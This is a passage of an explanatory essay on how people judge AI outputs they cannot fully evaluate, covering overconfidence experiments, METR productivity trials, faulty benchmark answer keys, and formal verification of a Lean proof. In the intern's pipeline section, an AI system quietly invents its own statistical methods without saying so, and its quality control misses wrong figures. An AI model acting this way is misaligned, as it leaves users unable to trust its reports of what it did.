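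The second experiment added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

| Group | Actual score | Guessed score | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Using ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three and a half points, but they overestimated their performance by about as much with it as without it. This comparison doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first experiment had suggested a larger bias with AI, but its no-AI comparison came from an earlier study of different people.

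Participants also rated their confidence in each answer out of 100. With ChatGPT, the average was 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. Without it, the averages were 78 and 73. Both groups were therefore slightly less confident when they were wrong. If we compare one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time with AI and 61 percent without, compared with 50 percent by chance. Mahran's argument assumes that an evaluator either perceives a difference or doesn't, but people seem to partly perceive some of their mistakes. Even so, the three-point drop in confidence with ChatGPT is too small for anyone to act on.

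People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly judged their own scores slightly less accurately (the correlation was about 0.2).

GPT-4o is long out of date, and a more recent experiment found errors in the opposite direction. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, some with an AI assistant and one without, predicted their scores on a short final test. On average, they guessed too low, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The test may have been too easy to reveal overconfidence. In the group without AI, 64 of the 146 people got every answer right or every answer wrong, and someone with a perfect score cannot guess too high. Together, the two studies suggest that people misjudge their own scores and that how they do so depends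 on the test. Neither shows that AI reliably makes the error larger. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small-to-moderate declines in the accuracy of such judgements among people who routinely hand their thinking to AI, but the review was designed to look for negative effects.

Commentators often explain overconfidence with a finding from 1999, when the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning asked students to estimate how they ranked against others on tests. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts that those in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills such people lack are the same ones they would need to notice their mistakes. This argument is close to Mahran's step 4.

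Critics replied that much of the pattern could come from arithmetic. If nobody had any insight into their own ability and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, people in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 52 points. People in the top quarter, who average about the 87th, would underestimate themselves by about 22. A graph of these guesses would look much like the famous one, even though the weakest students would be no worse at judging themselves than the strongest. Luck adds to the effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and would reasonably have expected to do better.

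To separate these explanations, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one term for a bias everyone shares and another for noise in people's self-knowledge. Among people without AI, both in their own experiment and in a replication of Kruger and Dunning with more than 3,000 participants, they found extra noise as well as a shared bias. Low scorers therefore did judge themselves less well, and the critics' arithmetic explained only part of the pattern. Among people using ChatGPT, they found no clear extra noise. The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves more than the highest, by about 4.5 points against 1.7 in the first experiment, but a shared bias could account for that gap. The extra noise may have been missing because people using ChatGPT differed little in skill. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 people scored 14, 15 or 16, close to what ChatGPT scored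 alone.

The highest scorers overestimated themselves too, with and without AI, so overconfidence is not confined to the weakest.

### Developers who misjudged their speed

Experienced people can misjudge how much an AI system helps them, even on work they know well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and AI was then allowed or forbidden at random for each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and logged their hours, and other developers on the projects usually reviewed the finished work.

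| Estimate of AI's effect | Change in time per task |
|---|---:|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

After months of AI slowing them down, the developers believed it had made them faster. They were hardly past their limit on the code, which they understood as well as anyone. But they couldn't tell how long each task would have taken without AI, because they never saw the same task done both ways. The analyst had the same difficulty with her discount. In principle, each developer could have compared the tasks done with AI to those done without it, but each had only about 15 tasks, of very different sizes, so they would have learned little from the comparison.

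The trial covered 16 people using the tools of early 2025, and METR warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later systems. Its follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest, but it considers the data a poor guide to the size of the speedup.

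The measurement had become harder mainly because the developers now depended on AI. Many declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants admitted to withholding tasks they would have hated to do by hand, which were the ones where AI would have helped most. One finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also could no longer say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. A randomised trial can reveal a misjudgement that participants can't notice themselves, but only if enough of them are still willing to work without AI.

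METR has since tried substitutes for its earlier trial that take less work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026) also had an AI system read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions and guess how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates of time saved ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across seven people. This method still relies on a guess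 about how long unassisted work would have taken, but the AI system makes it instead of the developer.

People can misjudge simple tasks too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on such tasks more often than a separate group predicted they would use it themselves, and found no evidence that it saved time or effort.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton coined the term *Gell-Mann amnesia* for a habit of newspaper readers. An expert reads an article about her own field, finds it full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes an article about something else. Crichton named it after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

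*AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (King, 2025) applies the idea to AI. King, who works in programme evaluation, always has to correct the drafts an AI system writes on his own subject. Yet when he asked one in a supermarket which gluten-free flour to use for fish batter, he bought what it recommended without questioning it. He worries more about a consultant who has an AI system summarise the research in a field she doesn't know and then builds a whole project on the summary. His advice includes writing down one's own ideas before asking the system, to have something to compare its answer with.

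The story is plausible, but King cites no study of the effect, and none of the experiments above tested it. A proper test would show people an AI system's mistakes in their own field and then measure how much they trusted it in another. The nearest evidence comes from *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which asked users how encountering an AI system's false statements had affected them. Forty-nine percent reported no change in their trust, 20 percent a small loss and 31 percent a large one. Unchanged trust does not necessarily indicate amnesia, because a user who already expected mistakes would have no reason to trust the system less. One participant described the opposite habit, saying they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about.

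Crichton limited the effect to the media. The Mind Collection quotes him as saying that it "does not operate in other arenas of life", where people soon discount someone who keeps misleading them. An AI system that talks with the same person every day may be more like an acquaintance than a newspaper. The effect also assumes that experts find press coverage of their own field full of errors. The forum post *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* describes one expert who has not found this in leading newspapers.

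Carrying a judgement from one field to another can also be a mistake. AI systems are so uneven that errors in an expert's own subject may be weak evidence of how reliable the systems are in another, where they could be better or worse. After finding such errors, it is sensible to look for evidence about the other subject.

### Finding out anyway

The analyst can discover the leak without knowing what leakage is. If she withholds 200 customers before handing over the records, as she did with the last weeks of ice-cream sales, she can run both models on those customers and see one model's score drop from 90 percent to 65. In Mahran's terms, the analyst together with her withheld data is a different evaluator with a finer partition.

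Someone who notices different things can also reveal the gap. Suppose a statistician always looks for leakage but never checks the sums. His groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. He approves reports that the analyst would reject, and she approves reports that he would reject, but together they can separate all four. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator improves what a group can tell apart exactly when the newcomer can separate some pair that the others can't. A second analyst with the same training adds nothing, however diligent she is. On this account, asking the same AI judge five times adds nothing either, because all five verdicts come from the same partition.

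Choosing whom to ask is difficult, since someone who has never heard of leakage won't look for a leakage expert. Disagreement between evaluators can help people notice that they are past their limit. When two AI systems gave the analyst different estimates of the discount's effect, she realized that she couldn't tell which was right. Agreement is less informative, because both evaluators may miss the same problem.

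She can also test herself. A specialist could prepare ten reports, five with leaks and five without, and ask her to mark each one as sound or unsound. If she marks all ten as sound, she has missed every leak, however sure she felt. Someone else has to prepare the reports because she could not sort them herself. The specialist also has to be right about which reports have leaks, and that can't be taken for granted, since researchers have found errors in published datasets.

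## Data scientists, unfamiliar fields and faulty answer keys

A data scientist can score predictions in fields she has never studied. If a hospital gives her 10,000 scans with a radiologist's verdict on each, she can train a model on most of them, count its mistakes on the rest and calculate a margin of error, without knowing what a tumour looks like. The same steps work for proteins or legal contracts, so data scientists were scoring work they couldn't judge long before most people had used a chatbot. But she relies on the labels for everything she knows about the field, and if they are wrong, her results will contain the same errors without any sign of them.

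### Five tools at one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes eleven months in 2019 when managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital considered five AI tools. The managers were better placed than a data scientist to judge them, because they had medical training and most still read scans.

| Tool | Task | Published accuracy | After the hospital's trial |
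|---|---|---:|---|
| Brain tumour | Outline three regions of a tumour | 0.79, 0.91, 0.84 | Went forward |
| Bone age | Estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Went forward |
| Chest triage | Move urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97 | Went forward |
| Mammography | Find and classify suspicious regions | 0.93 | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | Classify a region that a physician has marked | 0.88 | Unclear |

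Most of these figures are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tumour figures instead measure how closely the tool's outline matches an expert's.

The managers tested all five tools on the hospital's own cases, using answers from their own radiologists, and found every tool disappointing. Looking at the brain tumour tool's outlines, one manager complained that "it takes half the scalp with it".

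When they looked for causes, they found that the experts who had labelled data for the developers had not worked as radiologists normally do. Lebovitz and colleagues call experts' recorded answers *know-what* and their working practice *know-how*. For example, radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards skipping this step as malpractice. The radiologists who read images for the mammography tool's developers skipped it so that people and software would work from the same image. The tool's reported lead over radiologists, 0.11 in AUC, is therefore weak evidence that it would outperform radiologists who work normally.

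The managers also came to doubt their own answers. Two radiologists may give different bone ages for the same hand, and one radiologist may give different ages on different days. The hospital used the average of two readings, so if one radiologist said 8 years and the other said 10, the correct answer for the tool was 9, which neither of them believed. For the chest tool, the managers reclassified an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal, so the correct answers changed while the software stayed the same.

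These doubts also apply to the disappointing trials. The mammography tool's developers had scored it against biopsies, and the ultrasound tool's developers had used laboratory results or a physician's diagnosis a year later. For most cases, the hospital scored both tools against one radiologist's opinion, so a tool that was right more often than that radiologist would have looked bad. One manager said that both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong in the mammography trial. The study shows that the developers' scores did not hold at the hospital, but for these two tools it can't show how much of the gap was due to the tools themselves.

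Three tools went forward even though nobody had established how accurate they were. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so a false alarm did little harm.

Results from 2019 tools don't show how well AI reads scans today, but current scores still depend on who supplied the answers the tools are scored against. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf (2023) advise managers to check where those answers came from before relying on a tool's headline accuracy.

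### A better system with a lower score

Lebovitz and colleagues cite research estimating that diagnostic errors occur in 10 to 20 percent of cases. Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 10. System A answers 98 questions correctly, and its two mistakes are on questions where the key is right. System B answers 95 correctly, and its five mistakes repeat errors in the key.

| | Points where the key is right (90 questions) | Points where the key is wrong (10 questions) | Score | Correct answers |
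|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System A | 88 | 0 | 88 | 98 |
| System B | 90 | 5 | 95 | 95 |

As with the bank's fraud software, the better system finishes behind, here by seven points. If $T$ is the number of questions a system answers correctly, $r$ the number it gets right where the key is wrong, and $m$ the number on which it repeats the key's error, then:

$$\text{score} = T - r + m$$

For A this gives 98 − 10 + 0 = 88, and for B, 95 − 5 + 5 = 95. B's score is accurate only because its undeserved points happen to equal the points it unfairly lost. A perfect system would score 90. A system that had learned from the same experts or textbooks as the people who wrote the key might beat that by repeating some of the key's errors.

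A data scientist who doubts a ranking usually collects more data, which would make things worse here. With 10,000 questions and the same proportion of errors, the scores would still be 88 and 95 percent, and the narrower margins of error would make her more confident in the wrong winner.

### Errors in the hardest exams

The usual way to find questions hard enough to test the strongest AI systems also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist questions from many academic fields, excluded questions that the AI models of the time could answer. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key. If the models solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions probably remain too, since a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key,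 so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. If the models solve 95 percent of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions are faulty. Reviewers can remove some of these later, but this gets harder as models improve.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited the physics part of this exam and five other physics benchmarks. Experts wrote the questions in three of the six. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored on those three before and after the audit.

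| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

Sous (2026), who took part in the audit, recalls in *Is Physics Dead?* that the low scores had made physics look like one of the last subjects that AI could not do well. Sous notes that the scores had also seemed plausible, because much of a physicist's work is deciding which calculation to do. But the audit found a genuine physics error in only 12 of 250 answers that the benchmarks had counted as wrong, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

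Some of the other 238 came from questions with missing assumptions or wrong reference answers, and only a physicist could have found those. Others came from the scoring program. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, and the program gave no points for the model's answer, $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. A data scientist who knew no physics could have found that the two expressions are equal by setting $P$ to 1, since both then come to 0.136.

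The corrected scores also need careful reading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3 percent of 202 questions (about 95 correct answers) to 78.7 percent of 116 (about 91), so the rise came from removing 86 questions. For this benchmark, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so they didn't check questions where its answer matched a wrong key. This probably inflates its corrected score a little, but it can't explain most of the rise, because the scores of two models from other companies rose by 29 and 24 points on the same questions.

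The exam's scores also reach people who have no way to judge the answer key. In a lecture published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told delegates at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting that "the singularity is here". EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports that he cited Humanity's Last Exam, on which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had scored 67.7 percent with the help of tools. Many of the model's failures, at least in the physics part, were due to faults in the exam, but a finance minister would naturally assume that the model had answered the other third incorrectly.

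### Physicists who corrected their own answers

Careful experts make such errors even in their own specialty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists who had solved them but not published the solutions. Each problem would typically take a leading expert up to a day and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, it did not exclude problems that AI could solve.

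OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 percent of the problems, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese popular-science article, recounts that the team then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in those solutions. The specialists rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

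Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrections. If "nearly 90 percent" means 44 problems out of 50, five answers in the original key were wrong, the same one-in-ten rate as in the 100-question example. A data scientist scoring Astra against that key would have reported about six failures and could not have known that only one was real.

### Rechecking the disagreements

Practitioners who suspect that an answer key contains errors often propose having an expert recheck every question on which the key and the system disagree. The expert should do this *blind*, without knowing which answer came from the key. This takes much less time than rechecking everything. For the 50 physics problems, it would have taken about six days of expert time instead of about fifty.

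In the 100-question example, A disagrees with the key on 12 questions and B on five. If an expert rechecks A's 12 and restores the points it should have had, A rises to 98. If she does the same for B, all five disagreements turn out to be errors in the key, and B rises to 100. The worse system still wins, because it keeps its points for the five wrong answers it shares with the key. Rechecking works only if she corrects the key itself and then rescores both systems. A's disagreements expose all ten errors in the key, so B loses its five undeserved points and ends on 95, below A's 98.

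If she had only B to test, she would never find the shared errors this way. She could look for them by also rechecking a random sample of the questions on which B and the key agree. Five of those 95 answers are wrong, and a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 70 percent of the time. The physics problems could contain shared errors too. Some of the specialists had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so an AI's mistake could have entered the key, and a similar system might repeat it.

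The physicists knew which solution was theirs and which was Astra's when they rechecked them. A specialist in that position might defend her own work, or give up a correct answer after reading a fluent argument against it. Neither seems likely to have mattered much here, because a physicist can confirm a faulty step in a calculation herself. A radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour usually has no such step to check, so it matters much more that she doesn't know whose answer she is reading. Ideally she would write down her own verdict before seeing either answer.

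### Predictions without a key

An answer key covers only questions that somebody has already answered, but people often want a model to answer the others. Rachel Thomas, who worked in mathematics and machine learning for nearly 20 years before taking a master's degree in microbiology, gives an example in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026). In a *Nature Communications* paper, researchers used data on 22 million enzymes to build a model that predicts an enzyme's function from its amino acid sequence. They divided their data properly into training, validation and test sets. Then they applied the model to 450 enzymes whose functions were supposedly unknown and checked three of the predictions in a laboratory.

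Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist, had studied one of the 450 for more than a decade. She knew the prediction for it was wrong because she had already disproved it in her laboratory. When she went through the rest, she found hundreds of errors.

Three laboratory tests could have missed a problem on that scale. If half of the 450 predictions were wrong, three chosen at random would still all be right about one time in eight.

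A data scientist could have caught some of the errors herself. The model gave 12 different enzymes the same very narrow function, which she could have found by counting how often each prediction occurred. Another 135 of the "novel" results were already in UniProt, a public database of proteins, and she could have found them by searching it for all 450. Catching other errors required some knowledge of biology. For example, the model predicted that one enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli* makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't make. Catching the error that started the investigation required someone who had worked on that particular enzyme.

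Thomas counts the 135 known results as data leakage, the same fault that inflated the accuracy of the supermarket analyst's customer model. Checks for leakage take little effort and suit a data scientist's skills, but while a clean result shows that the test was fair, it doesn't show that the answers were right. The usual defence against leakage is to keep a benchmark's answers secret so that AI systems can't memorise them, but this can make errors in the key harder to find because outside experts can't see the answers to correct them. The Yale auditors couldn't obtain the official solutions to CritPt, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 percent against those solutions on the 56 problems they audited, before they reworded any questions. Its published score on the full set of 70 had been 32.3 percent.

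Nobody was responsible for catching the errors in the enzyme paper. De Crécy-Lagard happened to read it, and then had to assemble a team and get through several rejections before a journal published her rebuttal in 2025.

### How far the experts agree

A data scientist who can't tell whether a label is right can still ask two experts to label the same cases and see how often they agree. One of the radiology managers admitted having no idea how consistent the hospital's own bone age readings were, and without that number nobody could say how well a tool should score.

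Suppose two radiologists answer yes or no to each scan, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under the same assumptions, a data scientist who observes 82 percent agreement can infer that each radiologist is wrong about one time in ten. She should be suspicious of a tool that matches one of them 95 percent of the time. A perfect tool would match only 90 percent of the time, so this one has probably learned some of that radiologist's mistakes.

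Raw agreement is misleading when most cases are alike. If two people each flag 5 percent of scans at random without looking at them, they agree on 90.5 percent. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two people who never looked at the scans get a kappa of 0. If two radiologists flag scans at the same rate and agree on 97 percent of them, their kappa is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68.

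Low agreement among experts is a clear warning that an answer key may be faulty, but experts can also agree on a wrong answer, as several biologists might have done about de Crécy-Lagard's enzyme before her experiments.

### Criteria and raw outputs

Another common proposal is to have an expert in the field approve the criteria for a good answer before anyone scores the system. This would help with gross mismatches, such as a mammography test that leaves out the patient's earlier images. But experts wrote all the questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and the Yale auditors still had to repair 29 of the 49 they kept. Advance approval might not have caught the problem in the enzyme paper either, since its test looked sound until someone read the predictions.

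It may also be impossible to settle the criteria in advance. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, the written version of a talk by Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, discusses *criteria drift*, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues identified. People need criteria to grade a system's outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. A lawyer who approves "the summary must cover every obligation in the contract" may realize on reading the tenth summary that she also cares about their order. An expert should therefore approve criteria after grading a batch of real outputs, and should expect to revise them.

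Husain's main advice is to read those outputs. He tells teams to go through *traces*, which are records of what a system did at each step, note what went wrong, and sort the failures into kinds. The team can then count something specific, such as how often the system failed to pass a customer to a human, instead of relying on a ready-made score for "helpfulness", as many teams do. Most outputs are free of any given fault, so he also warns against reporting a checker's accuracy alone. He recommends reporting *recall*, the share of real faults that the checker catches, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real.

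The hospital's experience supports him. Overlap scores of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 did not reveal that the brain tumour tool would include part of the scalp, but the managers, who were radiologists, saw it as soon as they looked at a picture. A data scientist who read all 450 enzyme predictions would have noticed the 12 repeats but missed the mycothiol. Husain therefore wants experts in the field to do the labelling and to look at raw data instead of summary scores. He also thinks data scientists should stay sceptical of the labels they get back.

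### The intern's pipeline

Specialists in medicine or biology face the same difficulty when they depend on code. In an essay on a Boston University website, an intern at a pharmaceutical company describes using AI to build software that finds published studies, screens them and extracts their statistics. The intern had a medical degree and a background in biostatistics but no training in software engineering.

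The results looked good for about an hour, until the intern found wrong statistics, missing results and references to the wrong papers. The AI system's own quality control had missed all of these errors. Reading the code by hand showed that the system had made up its own methods from a web search instead of using established ones, and hadn't mentioned it. The intern could recognise this because it concerned statistics, a field the intern knew.

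However, the intern couldn't meaningfully review the software engineering, so they asked colleagues and a manager for help. Those colleagues and the manager were computational biologists with little experience developing software in Python. In the end, everyone spot-checked the output instead of reviewing the code.

How useful that was depends on how many records they checked, a number the essay doesn't include. If 2 percent of the extracted statistics were wrong, a check of 30 would find no errors more than half the time, while a check of 150 would find none only about 5 percent of the time. Someone with the intern's training can easily do each check by opening the paper and comparing the numbers.

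Checking the studies that the software found can't reveal the ones it missed. The intern could test for missed studies by listing 50 that certainly belong in the results, from earlier reviews or a colleague's files, and counting how many the software had found. This would need no Python, but it would cover only the kinds of study on the list. Someone who could read the code might notice that it skips every paper whose results are in a scanned table.

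## Work that can be checked without being understood

The pharmaceutical intern could check an extracted statistic by opening the paper it came from, even though nobody on the team could properly review the code that extracted it. In a few fields, people can take this kind of checking much further and establish that an answer is right while understanding almost nothing about how an AI system found it.

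### Why checking can be easier than doing

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Working by hand, she may need two dozen trial divisions to find them. If an AI system offers 89 and 97, she can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing whether the system reasoned well or guessed.

The argument that people can judge systems far more capable than themselves generalises from cases like this. It has five premises:

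1. Finding a good answer means searching through many bad ones, while checking means testing only one.
2. A good answer comes with something that a fixed procedure can test.
3. The evaluator can afford to run that procedure.
4. The procedure rejects bad answers, however subtle the fault.
5. The procedure tests for what she actually wants.

If all five hold, the evaluator can check the system's answers as well after it improves as before, because she runs the same procedure on a brilliant answer as on a simple one.

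Factorising a number satisfies every premise, but many tasks don't. A delivery firm can measure a proposed route through 30 towns, but it can't tell from the route alone whether a shorter one exists. The supermarket analyst has nothing to test her discount estimate against. Checking a summary of a long report may take more time than she has. Software tests are easy to run but miss bugs, and a translation can pass a spelling check and still have the wrong meaning.

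Nobody has proved that doing a task is generally harder than checking it, even for tasks with a quick check. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but the problem is still open, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the "Final Boss" of mathematics. The evaluator doesn't need this premise. If computers could find a number's factors instantly, one multiplication would still show whether the factors were right. She only needs the check to fit her verification budget, even if doing the task would take no more effort than checking it.

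### Tests, scores and single moves

An output is *functionally correct* if it does the job someone asked for. Huyen considers functional correctness the most reliable measure of an AI system and recommends using it wherever possible. If the job was to book a table, people can check whether the restaurant has the booking. They can judge a program that plays Tetris by its score, and a system that schedules a data centre's workloads to save energy by the change in the electricity bill.

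Programmers have checked code without having to understand it since long before AI wrote any. To test a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a programmer can run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. She doesn't have to read the code or remember how to compute a greatest common divisor, as long as she has a few answers she trusts.

A few passed tests can mislead her, though. A function that subtracts the smaller number from the larger also returns 5 for 15 and 20, and it gets 8 and 12 and 6 and 9 right too. She sees the mistake only when she tries a pair such as 4 and 10, where the function returns 6 instead of 2. One failure proves the code wrong, but however many tests it passes, it could still fail on inputs she didn't try. HumanEval, an early benchmark of programming problems from OpenAI, has seven tests for a function that checks whether any two numbers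 in a list are closer together than a given distance.

Such benchmarks often give a system several attempts. A score called *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts passes every test. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will pass 66 percent of the time. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if she has the tests herself, because without them she has no way to choose between the three programs.

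Huyen points out that the result of a chess game is easier to judge than a single move, because a move's value depends on everything that might follow it. Huyen therefore expects functional correctness to become more useful as AI systems improve. When a system can complete a whole job, people can measure the result instead of having to grade the system's help with one part.

Checking work without understanding it is plausible for quick, repeatable jobs. Tetris gives a score within minutes, and two chess engines can play a thousand games overnight. A business also has a measurable result, the money it makes, but nobody can run the business in Mollick's plan a thousand times.

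### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. If each whole number $x$ had a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below one million. There are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between this estimate and the true count never grows much faster than the square root of the limit of the count. For one million, that square root is 1,000.

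On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with only a four-page note. He held back the human-readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages when he asked Claude to write it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. His expertise had guided Claude through repeated attempts, but he said the system left him behind near the end. He admitted that he was presenting the argument before "having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so he couldn't vouch for the proof from his own understanding.

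Ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, and a computer checks it down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. AI systems have made this much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and had taken 11 days. Authors can also cite theorems from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, instead of proving them again.

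The phrase "checked in Lean" can still mean several things. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions that people should answer before relying on it, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
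4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to certify Alpöge's proof, and they published their verdict on the afternoon of 21 November.

They could settle the match with the intended theorem quickly because the vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib.

To compile the code, Lean must turn it into elementary proof steps without an error, which can require a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to endorse the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log for the Riemann proof, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the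 day of the release. Others who compiled the code got the same file of raw proof steps.

Code that compiles might still not prove the claimed theorem. An author could define an easier property, name it "RiemannHypothesis", and prove that. The author could also assume the hard part as an axiom, or leave a gap, which Lean permits if it is marked "sorry". To rule out a substituted statement, members of the community wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom the proof depends on. There were three, all standard in Lean.

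For the validity of the proof itself, he ran several checkers, most of them on an exported copy or on the compiled files. These were their results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official checker, run on its own | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | A separately written checker in the language Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
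| lean4lean | A checker written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |
| con-leche | A checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a system from Anthropic helped check a proof from Anthropic. But Claude Code only helped run programs that anyone can run without it, so the verdict does not depend on Claude's opinion of the proof. Sutherland posted the exported proof, the commands and a digital fingerprint of each file so that others can repeat the checks.

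### The kernel and its bugs

Much of Lean exists to help people and AI systems write proofs. Mistakes in those parts don't affect whether Lean accepts a finished proof, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every elementary step. Mathematicians who trust the kernel can therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

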